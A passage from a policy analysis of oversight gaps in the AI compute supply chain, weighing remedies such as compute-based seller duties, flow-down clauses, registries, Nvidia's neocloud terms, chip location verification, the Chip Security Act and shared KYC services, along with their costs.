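All this supports two views of the specialist suppliers. They may be a gap in oversight, because they run or house some of the world's largest training sites and have no duty to look at what happens there. Or they may hardly matter, because the government knows who the lab is and can impose duties on it directly.

The second view is much more convincing for information about models. The lab already has this information, and a law requiring Fluidstack to find it out would force the company to inspect its customer's most valuable secrets.

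The lab might be wrong or dishonest about how it used a site. For example, it might report that the site spent the spring serving customers when it was really training a model there. Fluidstack's power and network records could contradict that account, but only if Fluidstack had kept them and someone had the authority to ask for them. Suppliers can help check a lab's account in this way without watching for suspicious behavior.

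The obvious first step in stopping a lab's training run is to order the lab to stop, because the lab can pause the run everywhere at once and save its progress. If the lab refused, the government would need the operators to do it, and it would have to reach all of them at about the same time so that the lab couldn't move the work elsewhere. That requires an up-to-date list of sites and suppliers, which none of the state AI laws expressly requires labs to provide.

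Direct regulation of the lab is weakest on physical security, because the lab relies on the landlord to keep intruders out of the server hall. Anthropic can require guards and background checks in its contract with Fluidstack, and Fluidstack can pass the requirement on to Hut 8, but each step depends on someone checking that the next company complied.

So far, investors have learned more about these supply chains than safety regulators can be sure of learning. Anthropic's prospectus names several suppliers and describes the terms on which they can end their contracts, because people buying shares need to know whether the company will have enough chips.

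## Proposals for closing the gaps, and their costs

Several remedies would give governments the kind of information that investors got from Anthropic's prospectus, or make sellers act on what they already know. The table shows how far each would serve the four aims of oversight.

| Remedy | Who acts | Denying chips to restricted users | Knowing about large training runs | Protecting model weights | Stopping a workload |
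|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties triggered by compute sold | Any seller above a set amount | Helps if the amount is low | Helps | No effect | Helps if sellers must cut customers off |
| Flow-down clauses | Operators and resellers | Helps a lot | Supplies missing names | Only if the clause covers security | Shows whose machines to stop |
| Registration and shared reports | Sellers and a government office | Helps somewhat | Helps a lot | Only if registration requires security | Shows which companies to call |
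| Chip makers' conditions | Nvidia and its competitors | Helps, especially abroad | Helps little | Only if the terms cover security | Threatens future supply |
| Location reporting | Chip makers and owners | Detects smuggling only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Shared KYC services | Sellers and a specialist company | Helps somewhat | May expose split orders | No effect | No effect |

The remedies do little for model weights because they mostly concern customers.

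### Duties that follow the amount of compute

A law can base a seller's duties on the amount of computing sold, regardless of the seller's size. The remote access rule does this for Chinese customers abroad. Egan and Heim wanted a similar trigger for frontier developers, and suggested combining it with a light identity check on every cloud account. A neocloud with 20 employees and 30,000 chips would then have the same duties as Amazon when selling to a large customer.

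A trigger of this kind also limits a small seller's work. Suppose it were 760 H100s, the level in the remote access rule, for customers of any nationality. A neocloud with 2,048 H100s could have at most two customers above it at once, while CoreWeave could have about 1,000. Each of those customers would pay at least

760 × 8,760 hours × $2.20 ≈ $14.6 million a year.

If a lawyer charged $10,000 to investigate who owned the customer, the fee would be less than 0.1 percent of the revenue. The small neocloud would still need somebody who understood the rule, even in a year with no such customers.

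Electricity would be a more practical trigger for landlords. In May 2025, BIS advised companies to look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers (Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026). By Epoch AI's figures, 10 megawatts can run about 6,900 H100s. A landlord can easily tell whether its building exceeds that threshold, but a building well below it could still hold enough chips for a restricted user.

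This remedy leaves out customers who split their orders or hide behind a broker. It also misses a lab that runs its own machines in a leased building, since nobody is selling it computing. Egan and Heim wanted to keep the option of covering companies' in-house computing, but thought this would probably require a new executive order.

### Flow-down clauses

A neocloud could use a flow-down clause to learn the names of customers that a broker would otherwise keep to itself. The clause would require each reseller to verify its customers, report the large ones to the neocloud, and impose the same terms on the next reseller. Reporting matters as much as verification because the neocloud needs the names to add up the chips that Chinese customers are using.

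BIS already gives suppliers a reason to use such clauses. Its 2025 list of warning signs includes a cloud company that can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China. Ignoring a warning sign can be expensive. In July 2025, an exporter agreed to pay $140 million to settle a case based on what it had "reason to know", according to Morgan Lewis.

The law firm warns companies not to take "false comfort" in standard clauses or a customer's signature, and notes that some Chinese customers may be unable to sign a contract that accepts US export law. It suggests that each side instead promise to give the other accurate information, without endorsing any country's rules. A neocloud could then ask for an end user's name, but would still have to judge whether the answer was true.

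A small reseller can write the clause at little cost, but a broker that obeys it could lose its business, because the neocloud would learn the client's name and could then offer the client a lower price directly. The contract could forbid this for a year or two, or an independent company could hold the names and tell the neocloud only whether it needs a license.

Money-transfer companies such as Western Union have a similar problem because they sell through thousands of shops. US rules make both the company and the shop responsible for preventing money laundering. They can divide the work by contract, but both remain responsible, and the company has to monitor the shops and keep a list of them. When someone sends $3,000 or more, the company must also send the sender's name and address to the next institution with the payment. A similar rule for compute would require sellers to pass the end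 user's name and ultimate parent company along the chain with every large resale.

US rules require less of banks that serve other banks. An American bank that holds an account for a foreign bank must assess that bank, and can't serve one with no physical presence anywhere. For certain high-risk foreign banks, it must also find out whether they provide accounts to other foreign banks. But US regulators said in 2016 that American banks generally don't have to investigate a foreign bank's individual customers.

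A neocloud with a full flow-down clause would therefore know more about its resellers' customers than an American bank must know about a foreign bank's customers. This seems reasonable for large rentals, because a neocloud might have a dozen to check while a bank handles millions of payments. It would be hard to justify for every customer who rents one GPU for an afternoon.

### Registration and shared reports

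Each flow-down clause covers one chain of companies, so it can't reveal that a lab has bought from ten unrelated sellers. To detect that, a government needs a list of sellers and reports it can combine. Money-transfer companies have to register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and renew every two years. Compute sellers above a minimum size could similarly register their sites, chips and resellers, then report large customers' chip-hours each month, with every seller using the same code for a given customer.

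The registry would show which companies to call if the government had to stop a run at several sites at once. The government could also check it against sales records. If Nvidia's records showed that a neocloud had bought 5,000 chips and it had registered only 2,000, the company would have to explain where the other 3,000 were.

Sellers could also share warnings directly with each other, within the limits of antitrust law. Egan and Heim recommended guidance for compute sellers similar to a joint statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

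Shell companies would remain a problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it harder for customers to hide behind shell companies. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the register. A seller can still ask an American shell company who owns it, but can't count on the register to confirm the answer.

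A neocloud's report would mostly be an export from its billing system, and a programmer might need a few days to set up that export. The government's continuing costs would be larger. Egan and Heim put FinCEN's 2024 budget at $229 million, including funding for 350 staff, though FinCEN oversees a much larger industry.

An American registry would also miss foreign sellers such as Indosat. Banking regulators deal with a similar problem through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards and lists countries that fail to meet them. Its members then examine business with those countries more closely. Egan and Heim proposed a similar body for compute, and thought the United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries or companies that didn't cooperate.

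### Nvidia's terms for neoclouds

Nvidia can impose conditions on foreign sellers without waiting for a treaty, because most of them need its chips. By late November 2026, it reportedly wanted neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each needed before it would allocate GPUs. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information and notes that Nvidia has not published the requirements.

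Nvidia also reportedly requires cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia demands that foreign cloud companies earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

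A revenue share is a poor measure of how much computing Chinese labs get. A neocloud with $1 billion in annual revenue could earn $490 million from them and still meet Nvidia's condition. At $2.20 per GPU-hour, that would pay for renting about 25,000 H100s for a year, more than 30 times the threshold in the remote access rule. A neocloud with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to one Chinese lab would fail the condition, yet those chips alone wouldn't require a BIS license.

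On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would also have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The company said it would keep inspecting machines after delivery and apply the remote access rule worldwide. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to a neocloud that refused.

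These terms could close the gap between the chip maker and the end user faster than legislation could. But a customer list shows whom a neocloud plans to serve when it buys the chips, and its customers may be different a year later. Nvidia's terms also apply only to the companies it deals with, unless server suppliers such as Aivres pass them on. Neoclouds that buy secondhand chips or chips from another maker may also avoid the terms.

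Nvidia also has a conflict of interest as a regulator. It invests in neoclouds, sells to them and rents computing to its own customers, so a neocloud's customer list has commercial value to it. A company that Nvidia refuses may never learn why, while one that BIS refuses a license can at least point to a published rule.

For a small company, these checks mostly take time. Richard Rudometkin is an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a base in Malaysia. He called the new requirements "another hurdle" for customers that had already passed screening. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that he would still adopt the software if it helped customers get approved.

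### Chips that report their location

Fleet Intelligence judges a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In a system of this kind, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The time the reply takes sets a maximum distance between them:

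*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2,

where *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* the time for the round trip. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies in 2 milliseconds is no more than about 200 kilometers away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the key. With several servers in different places, the system can narrow down the location.

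Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET at Georgetown University that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to detect a chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai, but not one moved to the building next door. Fleet Intelligence also relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. In the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) mentions demonstrations of delay-based checks on the older H100s.

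A location report doesn't show who is using a chip. INF Tech's machines would have correctly reported that they were in Indonesia. The method would have been more useful for the GB300 rack that turned up in China, which would have either reported the wrong location or stopped reporting.

Nvidia's GPU monitoring software has been free since May 2026 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026), so even a small neocloud can afford it. But a bare-metal customer might have to agree to run it. Nvidia reports more than 100,000 monitored GPUs, which is probably 2 percent or less of the data-center chips it has sold.

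### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's July draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), offers several ways to verify that advanced chips are where they should be, including delay-based checks, periodic on-site audits, and certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips. CoreWeave could use the last option for its own foreign sites, but Nebius could not.

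The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and let it choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so an operator with enough warning could rearrange its machines before inspectors arrived. Rehman, who has no legal training, compares this unfavorably with nuclear inspections.

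Huizenga's June amendment (2026) began with an assessment of ways to tell whether someone had "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip. The word "accessed" could cover remote use, and detecting that would require information about customers as well as locations.

By early December, the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve it, did so on December 3. Congress had not yet released the final text. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would also address Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centers.

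The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia didn't comment on his account, but its decision to require similar software eight months later makes the association's objection hard to defend.

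Security is a more serious worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that required location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The danger depends on what the feature can do, since software that only reports a location gives an attacker less to exploit than a "kill switch" that can turn a chip off.

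Some policymakers have also wanted a kill switch in chips, which would help stop a workload when the operator refused to. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit it (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). A stolen key could let an attacker shut down thousands of customers at once. Cooperative operators can already disconnect their machines, so the switch would mainly help with the few that disobeyed an order.

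### KYC services that small sellers can buy

Sellers can outsource some checks to specialist companies, which already verify identity documents, search company registries and compare names with sanctions lists for banks and online businesses. The Commerce Department estimates that checking a customer takes 20 minutes, so a marketplace with 10,000 new customers would spend about 3,300 hours on checks. If an automated service charged $2 a customer, the bill would be $20,000, plus staff time for doubtful cases.

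Sellers could also share the results of their customer checks through a common service. A customer would prove its identity and ownership once, and every participating neocloud could rely on that check. The service might then show that one person controlled ten companies applying to ten different sellers, which no seller could see alone.

Banks have tried both arrangements. US rules let a bank rely on another regulated institution's identity checks if the two have a contract and the other institution certifies its program every year. Since 2014, Swift, which runs the main messaging network for international payments, has kept a registry where banks post documents about themselves for other banks to use. But Singapore's central bank and several commercial banks abandoned a shared KYC service in 2018 because it would have cost too much.

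If a shared service approved a well-disguised shell company, every seller that relied on it would accept the company too. The service would also hold ownership records and passports from the whole industry in one place, which would attract thieves. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a small neocloud remained liable when the service was wrong. If neoclouds did remain liable, careful ones might repeat the checks and save nothing.

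### Fixed costs and unwanted small clients

Heim et al. and the US Chamber of Commerce both worried that compliance costs would burden small providers most. Evidence from banking supports their concern. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 11 banks in 2020, compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act accounted for about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1 percent at the three largest. A difference of that size is a real disadvantage, but too small on its own to drive most companies out of business.

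Small companies may face a greater danger from their own suppliers, which could drop them as banks drop some clients. In what is called de-risking, a bank closes the accounts of a whole group of clients because checking them costs more than they bring in. The Treasury reported in 2023 that profitability was the main reason. The clients most affected included small money-transfer companies and foreign banks that sent few payments through US banks.

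Something similar had begun among neoclouds within weeks of the remote access rule, as lenders and server suppliers pulled back from Southeast Asia. They have reason to be careful because, as Morgan Lewis points out, export law forbids anyone to finance, store or service a controlled chip while knowing of a related violation.

A safe harbor would reduce this problem. If a neocloud completed a published list of checks, its lender and suppliers could rely on those checks unless they had specific evidence of a violation. The government would have to accept that some restricted users would still get through. Without a safe harbor, small honest companies could lose access to chips and loans, leaving more of the market to large ones.

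### Customers who leave

Egan and Heim accepted part of the trade group NetChoice's warning about foreign competitors. They thought that if the United States acted alone, the customers who cared most about privacy might leave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also describes limits on remote access as a trade-off between commercial competitiveness and national security.

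The objection is weaker for export controls than for general oversight, because losing Chinese customers is partly the purpose of the controls. It is also weaker while foreign neoclouds need American chips, since Nvidia's terms and the remote access rule still apply to the chips abroad. If Chinese companies began exporting competitive chips in large numbers, a neocloud in Malaysia could buy those and avoid both.

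### Privacy and the volume of reports

A trigger at 760 H100s would meet most of the Consumer Choice Center's privacy objection, because few individuals rent that many. Companies would still have reason to worry about who received their names, because a neocloud's customer list can reveal a start-up's plans to its competitors, whether it leaks from a government office or from Nvidia.

Too many reports can also make a system less useful. Egan and Heim argued that a scheme covering all AI models would "capture too much information to be useful". Banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in 2023. In a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, the median bank said law enforcement had followed up on only 4 percent of its reports.

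Investigators still find the collection useful. GAO estimated that about 72 percent of investigators at six federal agencies had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act between 2015 and 2018. An old report that nobody followed up can help when the same name appears in a new case.

Routine counts of compute would be much easier to handle than bank reports. If each of the 209 sellers that SemiAnalysis counted reported monthly on 20 large customers, the government would receive about 50,000 entries a year, which a computer could add up. But people would have to read any reports of suspicious customers, and a law that punished sellers only for failing to report would encourage them to report every doubtful customer, as banks do.

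Egan and Heim suggested another idea from banking, a financial reward for employees who report violations. In 2022, Congress increased such rewards for money-laundering cases. In several of the known chip rentals, people at the selling company knew who the user was. A reward would give one of them a reason to tell the government, even if the company had decided not to.
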